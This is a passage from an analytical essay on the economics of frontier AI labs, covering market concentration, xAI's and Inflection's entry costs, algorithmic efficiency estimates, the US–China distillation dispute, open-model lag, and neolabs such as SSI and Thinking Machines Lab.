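The economists Jai Vipra and Anton Korinek applied this kind of reasoning to AI early on, in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023). (A foundation model is a general-purpose model that others can adapt.) They concluded that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, meaning that one firm could serve it more cheaply than several. Training is expensive but each additional use costs little, so the average cost falls as a lab gains customers. One model can also do many jobs, which makes it cheaper for one company to cover them all. Scarce data, chips and researchers also make it harder to enter the market. They expected intense competition among models behind the frontier.

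Their September 2023 paper was partly a response to a leaked memo in which a Google engineer claimed that neither Google nor OpenAI had any protection from competitors. The evidence at the time seemed to support their view, since GPT-4 had a clear technical lead and OpenAI had most of the users.

Fourteen months later, the same economists described a very different market in *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024). They reported that 16 labs had produced models that outperformed the original GPT-4 on the LMSYS leaderboard. People compare two models' answers there, without a fixed test, and the results feed into a rating like those used in chess. On 4 November 2024, the best model from each of the top four labs scored as follows.

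| Lab | Model | Score | Chance of losing to the top model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT-4o | 1340 | – |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1303 | 55.3% |
| xAI | Grok-2 | 1290 | 57.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1286 | 57.7% |

The last column is calculated with the rating formula, in which a model that leads by Δ points wins with probability 1/(1 + 10^(−Δ/400)). A user who switched from the best model to the fourth-best would barely have noticed the difference. The original GPT-4 had a score of 1186, so the top model would have beaten it about 71% of the time.

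Prices fell as the models converged. OpenAI cut the price of generating a given amount of text by 92% in under 20 months, and many observers thought the leading labs were barely covering their running costs. Korinek and Vipra described this as close to Bertrand competition, in which no firm recovers its fixed costs. The price cuts support Patel's point about margins, because they happened even though there were only a few leading labs.

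The forecast of monopoly clearly failed in the short run, but the evidence against dominance by three or four firms is much weaker. Most of the 16 labs had outperformed a model that was by then 20 months old, which reflects the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability. Sales were also far more concentrated than capability. Products based on OpenAI's models, including those sold by Microsoft, accounted for 69% of spending on generative AI in 2023, compared with 7% for Google.

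Korinek and Vipra continued to expect concentration in the long run, because fixed costs were still rising quickly. If anything, they became more definite. In the abstract of their 2024 paper they warned of "greater market concentration in the future", and in the version published in *Economic Policy* (Korinek and Vipra 2025) they added natural monopolies to the warning. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Neural Network Effects* describes another way the market could tip towards one or two firms. A better model attracts more users, whose activity produces data that the lab can use to improve the model further. OpenAI had by far the most users in 2023 and still lost its technical lead in 2024, which suggests that this loop wasn't decisive.

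Labs may be able to protect themselves from competition through the products they build around their models. AI as Normal Technology's *Up the Stack* describes models as relatively interchangeable and cheap to switch between, and argues that labs are responding by building switching costs into these products. A company that has wired one lab's agents into its files, permissions and daily procedures can't easily leave, even if another lab's model is just as good. These switching costs would make Amodei's forecast more likely to come true, though for a reason more typical of ordinary business software than of cloud computing. They would also raise the cost of entry, since a new lab would have to pay to win customers away from established labs as well as pay for a model.

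### Inflection reaches the frontier and loses its staff

Two start-ups have tested how well a new lab can compete when it has a lot of money. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, started the smaller one, Inflection AI, with two partners in 2022, so it had expertise as well as capital. In June 2023 it announced that it had raised $1.3 billion from investors including Microsoft and Nvidia and was building a cluster of 22,000 H100 chips.

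In early March 2024, Inflection announced a model that, by its own account, came close to GPT-4's performance with 40% of the training compute. GPT-4 was a year old by then, but few companies had matched it. But Inflection lacked income, since its main product was a free chatbot called Pi.

Later that month Microsoft hired Inflection's co-founders and most of its staff, and agreed to pay the company $650 million for a licence. The fee was half of what Inflection had raised nine months earlier. Korinek and Vipra call this an "acquisition-by-proxy", because Microsoft got most of what it would have gained by buying the company. They list similar deals in 2024 between Amazon and Adept and between Google and Character.ai.

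Inflection's failure fits the view that only a few firms can afford to compete, but it had enough money to train a model. Without customers, it couldn't pay to keep training new ones. Its most valuable asset was its staff, who were free to leave. Amodei treats expertise as something that protects incumbents, and in this case an incumbent hired the entrant's experts.

### xAI buys its way in and becomes a landlord

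Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023 and spent far more. The company released its first model, Grok-1, that November. Grok-2 came out in August 2024 and soon put xAI third among labs on the LMSYS leaderboard, ahead of Anthropic. Korinek and Vipra took this as evidence that the frontier was open to anyone "willing to spend the requisite amounts".

Those amounts became public when xAI's owner, Musk's rocket company SpaceX, sold shares. xAI had bought the social network X, formerly Twitter, in March 2025, and SpaceX bought the combined business in February 2026. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) reports the finances of X and xAI together as the company's AI segment.

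| AI segment, in billions of dollars | 2025 | First quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 3.20 | 0.82 |
| Operating loss | 6.36 | 2.47 |
| Loss before depreciation and certain other costs | 1.24 | 0.61 |
| Capital spending | 12.73 | 7.72 |

The last two rows add up to a rough cash requirement of $22 billion in 15 months, about 17 times Inflection's 2023 funding round. The figure for the AI lab alone is uncertain because the segment includes X's advertising business, and xAI had already spent heavily in 2023 and 2024. Still, this is probably the best available figure for what a determined entrant paid to stay near the frontier in 2025.

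Most of the money went on data centres. xAI opened the first part of Colossus, its site in Memphis, 122 days after starting work, and the first part of Colossus II in 91 days. SpaceX compares these times with about two years for an ordinary 100-megawatt data centre. This overstates xAI's advantage, because xAI fitted out existing industrial buildings while the benchmark is for construction on empty land, but the speed was still unusual. By spring 2026 the two sites provided about one gigawatt of computing power.

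A competitive model and a large audience added little to SpaceX's sales. The company reported that 117 million people a month were using Grok's features in March 2026, and that Grok had reached frontier level on GPQA Diamond, a test of expert scientific questions, within two years of its first release. Yet Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026) points out that the segment's first-quarter revenue of $818 million was about a third less than Twitter alone had once earned in a quarter.

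In May 2026 SpaceX agreed to rent a large part of this capacity to Anthropic. The contracts cover about 325,000 Nvidia chips at the two Colossus sites, for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. One month's rent at the full rate is more than the whole AI segment earned in the first quarter. The contracts will bring in about $45 billion if they run to the end, but after the first three months either side can cancel with 90 days' notice. SpaceX says it has enough capacity left to train its own models, including Grok-5.

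The rent is about $5.30 per chip-hour. Google also leases chips from SpaceX, paying $920 million a month for 110,000 of them, or roughly $11.50 per chip-hour, according to the newsletter robonomics (*SpaceX*). Google probably pays more because its chips are newer.

These leases helped raise the AI segment's revenue from $2.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $7.56 billion in the third (Gerut, 2026, *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*). Anthropic's rent at the full rate would account for about half of the third-quarter figure. SpaceX has also paid to obtain customers. In April it secured an option to buy Cursor, which makes a popular programming tool, for $60 billion in shares, nearly three times the cash that the AI segment needed over those 15 months. Gerut lists the acquisition among the reasons for the rise in revenue.

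xAI's history counts against the strictest version of the few-firms view, because an entrant did reach the top three in well under two years. It is harder to treat as an example for others. Musk could raise sums that almost no other founder could, X supplied data and users, and since the merger the lab has belonged to a company whose satellite internet business made an operating profit of $4.4 billion in 2025. Even with all this, its largest source of AI income by autumn 2026 appears to have been rent from labs whose models sell better.

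The leases show that entry can be less risky than its cost suggests. Inflection couldn't recover what it spent on payroll and experiments, but xAI could rent its chips to a competitor when its own models didn't earn enough to pay for them. SpaceX argues in its prospectus that "physical infrastructure, not models" will decide who wins. It has an interest in this view because it rents out compute, but a lender would also have good reason to prefer infrastructure. The protection from renting out chips depends on compute staying scarce. An entrant that had to do so during a glut would recover much less, and Anthropic could end its lease with only 90 days' notice.

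## The view that followers can stay close for much less

Leading labs spend much of their money finding out what works. A follower can avoid some dead ends, wait for chips to get cheaper and learn from the leaders' finished models. Some people conclude that a lab can stay a few months behind the frontier for a small fraction of the cost of leading. A Google engineer made an early version of this argument in a memo that leaked in 2023. The evidence supports much of this view, but the best-known figure, the $5.6 million that the Chinese lab DeepSeek reported for training one of its models, is a poor guide to how much a follower saves.

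### Why a given level of capability gets cheaper

Matching an old model gets cheaper for two reasons. Chips do more arithmetic per dollar each year, and better methods get the same result from less arithmetic. The cost of the training run is therefore:

cost of matching a past model = operations it once needed × price per operation now ÷ gain in algorithmic efficiency since

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, made an early measurement of the efficiency term. They found that by 2019 researchers could match AlexNet, a landmark image-recognition network from 2012, with 44 times fewer operations. Over the same seven years, hardware improving at the pace of Moore's law would have made each operation 11 times cheaper, or about 1.4 times cheaper each year. Together, the two gains would have cut the cost of matching AlexNet by a factor of about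 480.

Language models seem to be getting cheaper much faster. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency rises about sixfold a year. Suppose a lab spends $1 billion on a training run, and the work chips do per dollar grows about 1.35-fold a year. After three years, algorithms would be 216 times as efficient (6³), and chips would do about 2.5 times as much work per dollar (1.35³). Together these would reduce the cost by a factor of about 530, so a follower could match the run for about $2 million.

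Ho and colleagues reached the sixfold figure by putting 179 models on a single scale of capability, using their scores on 38 benchmarks (standard tests). They then had to separate the effect of better methods from the effect of more compute. They assumed that a model's capability C depends on its training operations F like this:

C = k log F + b

Here k is how much capability increases with extra compute, and b is the quality of the methods. If b rises by Δb in a year, the operations needed for the same capability fall by a factor of exp(Δb/k). Ho and colleagues estimate Δb at 0.297 and k at 0.168, so the factor is just under six.

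The weak point is the estimate of k. Measuring it required families of models that a developer had trained with the same methods but different amounts of compute. Enough data existed for only three families, all of them versions of Meta's Llama, and the estimate depends heavily on which one is used.

| Family used to estimate k | Efficiency gain per year | Cost of matching a $1 billion run after three years |
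|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 4-fold | $6.4 million |
| Llama | 5-fold | $3.3 million |
| Average of the three | 6-fold | $1.9 million |
| Llama 3.1 | 20-fold | $51,000 |

Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to drop it. Their full range runs from no gain to a 50-fold gain a year. With no gain, the follower in the example would still have to pay about $400 million.

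The formula also covers only the final training run. A lab repeating a three-year-old result would still need staff, data and some experiments. Customers would have little reason to pay for a model that old, so a follower that wants to compete has to match a much more recent one.

### Gains that only large labs get

A single yearly rate assumes that every new method saves the same proportion of compute at any scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption. Earlier research had credited better algorithms with a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed the improvements from a small modern language model and measured how much more compute it then needed. Together, the improvements they tested gave less than a tenfold gain. They estimated that the ones they hadn't tested would add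 less than another factor of ten, which leaves most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained.

Most of the rest seems to come from replacing the LSTM, a design that processes text one piece at a time, with the Transformer, which can process a whole passage at once. Many language models used the LSTM until about 2017, and nearly all current ones use the Transformer. In the experiments, the Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a better one. The more compute a lab has, the more it gains from the switch. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that algorithmic progress has helped large developers more than small ones. They extrapolated a long way to reach this conclusion, since none of their models had more than about 29 million parameters.

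This matters for the $2 million example because measured efficiency can rise without any new invention. If labs kept using the same Transformer and only trained bigger versions each year, its advantage over an LSTM would keep growing, and a statistician might record that as algorithmic progress. That growth would save nothing for a follower trying to match a recent model, which is also a Transformer. The sixfold average may therefore overstate what a follower saves. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that they lacked the data to test how the gains depend on scale.

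*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, raises the possibility that researchers are cutting the cost of existing capabilities faster than they extend the frontier, which would help small labs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) offers a different reading of Gundlach's result, in which labs may have found methods that suit large scale because they were scaling up and looked for such methods. If so, a lab short of compute could look for methods that work well with less.

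### A lab with a tenth of the compute

Anson Ho, who also led the benchmark study, asks in Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) whether a lab with a tenth of the leaders' compute can make up the difference. The smaller lab can try to invent better methods than the leaders, copy their methods, or train on their models' outputs. Ho judges each approach by whether it helps the smaller lab more than it helps the leaders, since a tenfold gap stays tenfold if both benefit equally.

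Ho thinks the leaders probably innovate faster than labs with less compute. Testing ideas takes compute, especially testing whether they still work at scale. The leaders can also pay researchers more. Ho puts pay for junior research scientists at around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000–200,000 at DeepSeek. Large Transformer-based language models, the scaling laws that predict how they improve with compute, and reasoning models (which write out long working before they answer) all came from Google or OpenAI. Still, scarcity may encourage invention. DeepSeek developed several widely admired techniques for saving compute, and a small lab risks less money on an untried method than a lab whose runs cost many times as much.

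Followers can copy new systems quickly. A small academic team came fairly close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its announcement and with little public information about how it worked. The team's system scored about 80% on a standard measure, compared with AlphaFold 2's 90%, and probably took around half the compute to train. Several labs also produced reasoning models within months of o1, OpenAI's first. Epoch AI estimates that one of these, DeepSeek's R1, took about a tenth of o1's training compute, though its figure for o1 is close to a guess.

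Ho nevertheless doubts that copying can make up for a tenfold gap. Even a lab that understood a new method immediately would need perhaps three months for a training run, and the leaders would keep improving meanwhile. The leaders can also copy the followers, particularly when followers publish their models. Economists find that firms benefit modestly from each other's research. In one study, when other firms with similar technology raised their research spending by 10%, a firm's market value rose by 2–3%.

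Training on a stronger model's outputs, known as distillation, is the most promising option because it mainly benefits the weaker lab. DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family. One with 32 billion parameters scored 94.3% on a mathematics benchmark, close to R1's 97.3%. Without distillation, a lab would need vastly more pre-training compute to reach such a score. On the science test GPQA Diamond, distillation reduced the compute needed only several-fold, and the smallest distilled model, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored less than half as well as R1. Models that do well on the tests a lab targeted can also be weaker on other tasks. For example, OpenAI's "mini" models often do worse when a task depends on recalling facts.

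A lab doesn't need many outputs to distil a model. DeepSeek used about 4 billion tokens (pieces of text, usually shorter than a word) to distil R1. Ho estimates that MiniMax, another Chinese lab, could have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude, if Anthropic's allegations against it are correct. But a lab that wants a model to reason well across many kinds of work probably also has to train it by trial and error, which takes additional compute.

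Ho guesses that distillation makes a lab's compute several times more effective across a broad range of skills. Ho concludes that even when distillation is combined with the other two options, a lab with a tenth of the compute probably can't fully catch up, but stresses that the evidence is limited. The leaders could also make catching up harder by not releasing their best models.

### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million left out

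DeepSeek published its figure in December 2024, in a technical report on its V3 model. It calculated the figure by multiplying the chip-hours of the final training run by a rental price of $2 an hour. DeepSeek acknowledged in the report that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments. The figure also excluded salaries and the up-front cost of buying chips.

The figure is believable as the price of one run. Epoch AI estimates that R1, which DeepSeek built on V3, took about 4 × 10^24 operations, which would cost $5.6 million at the price worked out earlier of $140 million for 10^26 operations. DeepSeek certainly spent more on research in total. If it divided its compute as OpenAI did in 2024, with about a tenth going to final runs, it would have spent over $50 million on research compute for each run of this size.

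The run does seem to have used unusually little compute for the model's capability. In the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, DeepSeek's May 2025 version of R1 scores 142.2 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released three months earlier, scores 142.0. Epoch AI estimates that Claude's training used about eight times as much compute as R1's. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, three months of general progress would account for a factor of only about 1.6. The rest could reflect better methods, distillation, or Anthropic having enough compute that it didn't need to use it sparingly. Both scores could be off by several points, so the models may not be equally capable.

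In a joint advisory on Chinese distillation (2026), the US National Security Agency (NSA), the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI also call the $5.6 million misleading, arguing that it leaves out the true cost of the data DeepSeek got from American models. That is a fair point in principle, because a distilled model relies on research that someone else paid for. But the agencies list a dozen American models that they say DeepSeek used for V3 and R1 between late 2024 and mid-2025, and most of these came out after DeepSeek had published its figure. Two of them, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out after mid-2025. Most of the list therefore can't apply to the run that cost $5.6 million, though it may be right about later versions of V3 and R1.

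### The accounts of MiniMax and Z.ai

Two other Chinese followers, MiniMax and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), have published much fuller accounts because they had to issue prospectuses to list on the stock market in January 2026. Epoch AI took these figures from the prospectuses.

| Millions of dollars | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 53 | 27 |
| Research compute | 142 | 183 |
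| Inference compute | 38 | 9 |
| Staff | 48 | 72 |
| Other spending | 86 | 48 |
| Loss | 261 | 285 |

Losses here are spending minus revenue, excluding financing costs and changes in the value of financial liabilities. MiniMax spent about $6 for every dollar of revenue, and Z.ai spent nearly $12. Research compute was the largest expense at both companies, at two and a half to three times the cost of staff. Epoch AI also finds that they spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, so they still pay to find out what works even though they copy the leaders.

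At these rates, MiniMax would spend about $420 million in a year and Z.ai about $620 million. These figures are better estimates of the cost of following closely than $5.6 million, but they are far below the cost of leading. Anthropic's research compute in 2025, at an estimated $4.1 billion, was about 11 times Z.ai's yearly rate and 22 times MiniMax's.

Investors have been willing to cover losses of this size. Z.ai was worth $7 billion when it listed and about $65 billion by mid-July 2026, according to *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests AI models. Z.ai's revenue in 2025 was $105 million, with almost three times as much coming in the second half of the year as in the first.

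### The dispute over distillation

The role of distillation in the followers' success is now a diplomatic question. In their September 2026 advisory, NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique, but say these campaigns breached the American companies' terms of use, formed the "core" of the six firms' strategy, and made training a frontier model much quicker and cheaper.

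China's commerce ministry replied the next day that the claims were groundless, that developers everywhere use distillation, and that China would take countermeasures if the United States acted against its companies. Chen and Li (2026) add in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article in the state-run Global Times, that the agencies published no evidence. The agencies named the models and skills involved but published no data that would let an outsider check the accusations. The ministry also says that many American companies have distilled Chinese models. Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American developers have launched products based on Chinese open models. This differs from the distillation in dispute because the Chinese labs chose to publish those weights.

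The most detailed public evidence comes from a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company filings and other documents. Reuters reports in *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (carried by AsiaOne, 2026) that distillation has moved from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, for example, selected about 5,000 of o1's answers and turned them into 10,750 training examples for an Alibaba model. They also warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs.

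A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three spoke anonymously, and none gave a measurement of distillation's effect.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 gives some reason to side with the two who disagreed. The US agencies say Moonshot trained it on a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Kimi K3 came out on 16 July 2026, about five weeks after Fable 5. That might be long enough to improve a model with Fable's outputs in post-training, but it is hardly long enough to pre-train one with 2.8 trillion parameters. Moonshot must have needed a lot of its own compute and engineering first, even if earlier American models had supplied some of the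 data. Distillation could still have shortened Kimi K3's lag from six months to three.

### How many months behind

Estimates of the followers' lag in 2025 and 2026 mostly fall between three and eight months. Researchers usually measure the lag by finding when a leading model first reached a follower's score. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) applies this method to an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The lag had been 64 days when Moonshot released the weights in November, and it will grow daily until a better open model appears.

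| Date | Model and test | Lag | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Best open-weight models, Epoch Capabilities Index | 3 months | Epoch AI |
| Spring 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, nine benchmarks | 8 months | CAISI |
| May 2026 | Best open-weight models, Epoch Capabilities Index | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| July 2026 | Z.ai's GLM-5.2, general benchmarks | 6 months | CAISI |
| September 2026 | Open-weight models, furniture assembly from photos | 7 months | Epoch AI |
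| October 2026 | Z.ai's GLM-5.3, cybersecurity | 6–7 months | Epoch AI |
| December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, Artificial Analysis index | 3 months | Raschka |
| December 2026 | Amazon Ergo, Artificial Analysis index | 6 months | Raschka |

These figures don't show a clear trend. By Epoch AI's own measure, the gap widened slightly between October 2025 and May 2026. Raschka found lags at release of 71 days for Llama 3.1 in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3. The lag between countries is somewhat longer. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the lag ranging from four to 14 months.

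The choice of test probably explains much of the variation. Developers know the public benchmarks and can tune their models to them. CAISI also uses a private benchmark called PortBench, which requires a model to rewrite a program in another programming language. GLM-5.2 scored 75% on a well-known public programming benchmark and GPT-5.5 scored 81%, but on PortBench GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, finds that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two, though part of that difference may come from companies that host open models badly. The true lag across a wide range of work may therefore be closer to seven months than to three.

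How close a follower is to the leading models can depend on the task. Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at designing the visible parts of websites, according to rankings cited in Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). A week later, British and American government testers published results on cybersecurity tasks. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps on a simulated company network, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. The testers had switched off some of the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so ordinary users would see a smaller difference.

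A lag in months corresponds to a gap in compute. Suppose the leaders' training compute grows 4.3-fold a year, the long-run average, and their methods improve sixfold a year. Their models then improve as if compute alone were growing about 26-fold a year. At that pace, a lab with a tenth of the compute and equally good methods would be about eight and a half months behind (log 10 ÷ log 26, in years). A four-month lag corresponds to only a threefold gap, so a lab that stays four months behind with a tenth of the compute must get about 3.4 times as much from each operation as the leaders do. If the true lag is seven months, it needs to get only about 1.5 times as much.

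This rough calculation shows how a lab can spend a tenth as much and trail by only months, because the frontier moves so fast that even a large difference in compute corresponds to a short time. The calculation also fits Ho's guess that distillation gives a several-fold saving. If frontier training runs have been growing more slowly than 4.3-fold, as Kaplan's account of Claude suggests, the followers' advantage per operation would have to be larger. Compute doesn't explain everything, since Amazon has far more of it than Moonshot, yet its open-weight model Ergo was 175 days behind when it came out.

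Staying close has been much less profitable than leading. Anthropic's 2025 revenue was more than 40 times Z.ai's, but its spending was only about 16 times Z.ai's yearly rate by Epoch AI's estimate, or about 20 times using the $12.65 billion in Anthropic's draft prospectus. The gap in sales may shrink as followers' models become good enough for paid work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, write that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1, but that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can handle many of the programming tasks behind Anthropic's growth. By August 2026, Fireworks, which runs open models for customers, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice what OpenAI's developer service handled at the end of March. But those customers pay Fireworks, not the lab that trained the model.

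## The view that a small team with a new research idea can enter

Copying the leaders saves a new lab money but tends to keep it behind them. Some researchers think an entrant can do better by trying something the leaders aren't doing. In their view, the large labs spend most of their money on one method, training large language models with ever more data and compute, so a few strong researchers with a better method would need much less. The industry calls a company founded on this idea a neolab. Neolabs are research-first start-ups, usually founded by people who left a large lab, that raise large sums before they have a product.

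### The case that founders and investors make

The best-known advocate of this view is Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI in May 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) a month later. In a November 2025 interview with Patel, summarised in 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), Sutskever called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. He expected more data, parameters and compute to keep improving models, but not to repeat the leaps of the past decade. In his view, one of the models' most basic faults is that they generalise far worse than people do. If more compute can't fix that, the incumbents' lead in compute is a smaller advantage than it seems.

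Neolabs disagree about what should replace the current method. The venture capital firm Radical Ventures describes several approaches. Some labs are building world models, which learn from video and sensors to predict what will happen next in an environment. Others work on continual learning, because today's models stop learning when their training ends. Others are developing diffusion models, which write whole blocks of text at once, while most current models produce one token at a time.

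A large lab could try all of these. Leonis Capital, another venture firm, suggests that researchers leave anyway because they may believe in an idea more strongly than their employer does and want more compute for it than the employer will give them. The history of the Transformer offers some support for this. Google researchers invented it, but OpenAI, then a small lab, staked its future on scaling it up.

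Most of the people who publish this argument have invested in AI companies. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Labs Are Starting to Look Like Sports Teams* reports that new labs such as SSI claim talent, not compute, as their main advantage, and Sequoia has invested in SSI. Radical's report ends with a list of 15 AI companies it has backed and an invitation to neolab founders to get in touch. These firms know the labs well, but they also gain when the argument convinces other investors.

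### Why one count is 40 and another is 119

Leonis counts 119 neolabs that have raised a total of $94.3 billion since 2024, according to 新浪科技's *当估值变成招聘工具* (2026), a Chinese translation of the Leonis report. Kotite and Rosenberg, writing for Radical in *The Rise of NeoLabs*, count more than 40 that have raised over $40 billion in the same period. The average raised per lab is similar, roughly $800 million in the Leonis count and $1 billion in the Radical count, so the totals differ mainly because Leonis includes more companies.

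Leonis's definition is much broader, covering makers of humanoid robots, drug-discovery firms, Chinese labs and companies with substantial sales, such as the French developer Mistral. Radical counts labs that are led by researchers and pursue long-term technical breakthroughs, and it treats older model companies such as Cohere as forerunners. Timing may also matter. By Radical's figures, about $26 billion of its total arrived in the latest two quarters, and the pace was doubling every two quarters, so a count made a few months later would be far higher. Radical's count must predate its investment in Discovery Loop, because its list omits that company.

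Neither total specifically measures funding for frontier AI. Radical puts the neolabs pursuing general intelligence at $15 billion, compared with nearly $400 billion for the frontier labs. Leonis found that only 16 of the 119 labs it covered had disclosed any revenue. It also found that 90% of the capital had gone to research that is expensive to test, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that neolabs need little money.

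### Safe Superintelligence

In September 2024, when it had ten employees, SSI raised $1 billion at a valuation of $5 billion. In April 2025 it raised $2 billion at a valuation of $32 billion, from investors including Alphabet and Nvidia, according to IT之家's *英伟达投资OpenAI联合创始人苏茨克维AI实验室SSI* (2026). Nvidia invested again in July 2026, and eWeek's *Nvidia Backs Ilya Sutskever’s SSI With Reported $5B Investment* (2026) puts the amount at $5 billion.

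These three sums come to $8 billion. The true total may be nearer $12 billion, because 智东西's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？* (2026) reports that the data firm PitchBook puts SSI's funding at $7 billion before Nvidia's latest investment. SSI hasn't announced any rounds that would explain the difference.

SSI used to rely mainly on Google's own AI chips, under a supply agreement with Google. The July deal gives it access to Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newest system, which Nvidia (2026) expects to increase SSI's compute tenfold. SSI explained that its research had reached the point of being worth scaling up. Its president, Daniel Levy, wrote that deep learning happens when "a small, cracked [highly skilled] team operates a big computer" (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*). So even SSI doesn't argue that a good idea makes compute unimportant.

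SSI's team has stayed small. LinkedIn showed 33 people there in July 2026, while Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported more than 50 a month later. Daniel Gross, the third co-founder and SSI's first chief executive, left in June 2025.

By late August 2026 SSI had published no research and released no model. Gavin Baker, one of its investors, had said it would release its first model that month, but it doesn't appear to have done so by early December. Globes reported speculation that SSI had solved continual learning, with a model that updates its parameters as it reads a document. Current models hold new information only temporarily, in the text of a conversation. A working version would be strong evidence that a small team with a new research idea can enter, but the claim rests on rumours and on remarks by people close to SSI's investors.

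### Thinking Machines Lab

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab in 2025. Its seed round, the first money a start-up raises from investors, brought in about $2 billion at a $12 billion valuation, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia and Mira Murati's Thinking Machines Lab announce long-term AI partnership*. Andreessen Horowitz, which also invested in SSI, led the round, and Nvidia took part.

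In March 2026 Nvidia made another investment in Thinking Machines, of undisclosed size, and the company agreed to install at least one gigawatt of Vera Rubin systems from early 2027. Axios' *Mira Murati locks in massive Nvidia compute deal* (2026) notes that only the largest labs had approached that scale. The Next Web (2026) relays a Financial Times estimate that the supply deal is worth tens of billions of dollars. This fits Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion for a one-gigawatt data centre, about 19 times the company's seed round. Thinking Machines will therefore need to rent data-centre capacity, borrow or raise much more equity to use the systems.

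Thinking Machines Lab has been trying to raise equity, but a round at a $50 billion valuation fell through in late 2025. In September 2026 the company was in talks to raise $5–6 billion at a valuation of $40 billion or more, about half of it from Nvidia, according to Dina (2026), in *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise*. The details came from a briefing Andreessen Horowitz gave its own investors. The company was still preparing the round in early November, when Стаценко (2026), in *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд*, reported that a third of the team had left. Some of them had gone to Meta, and several founders had joined competitors.

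Thinking Machines has released more than the other two labs. It sells Tinker, a service for adapting models to particular uses, and in July 2026 it published an open-weight model called Inkling. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) acknowledges that the model is "not the strongest overall model available today, open or closed". Inkling did well at building web applications, scoring 1257 on a public leaderboard, just behind GPT-5.6 Sol at 1260. Claude Fable 5 scored 1329. The Chinese followers also do best at web design, so Inkling's score is weak evidence of its general ability.

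The announcement gives enough detail to estimate what Inkling's pre-training cost. Inkling uses 41 billion of its 975 billion parameters for each token, and it trained on 45 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb is six operations per active parameter per token:

6 × (41 × 10^9) × (45 × 10^12) ≈ 1.1 × 10^25 operations

At the earlier price of $140 million for 10^26 operations, a final run of this size would cost about $15 million. That is less than 1% of Thinking Machines' $2 billion seed round, so the company needed most of the money for other things.

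Inkling is weak evidence that a new idea can get a lab to the frontier, because its main technical ideas came from followers. 董's *前OpenAI CTO的首款AI大模型*, citing the Financial Times, reports that Inkling's design draws on DeepSeek-V3 and that its post-training used data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Murati is betting that customers want models they can adapt. That may be a good business, but it is closer to the follower's strategy than to Sutskever's.

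### Discovery Loop

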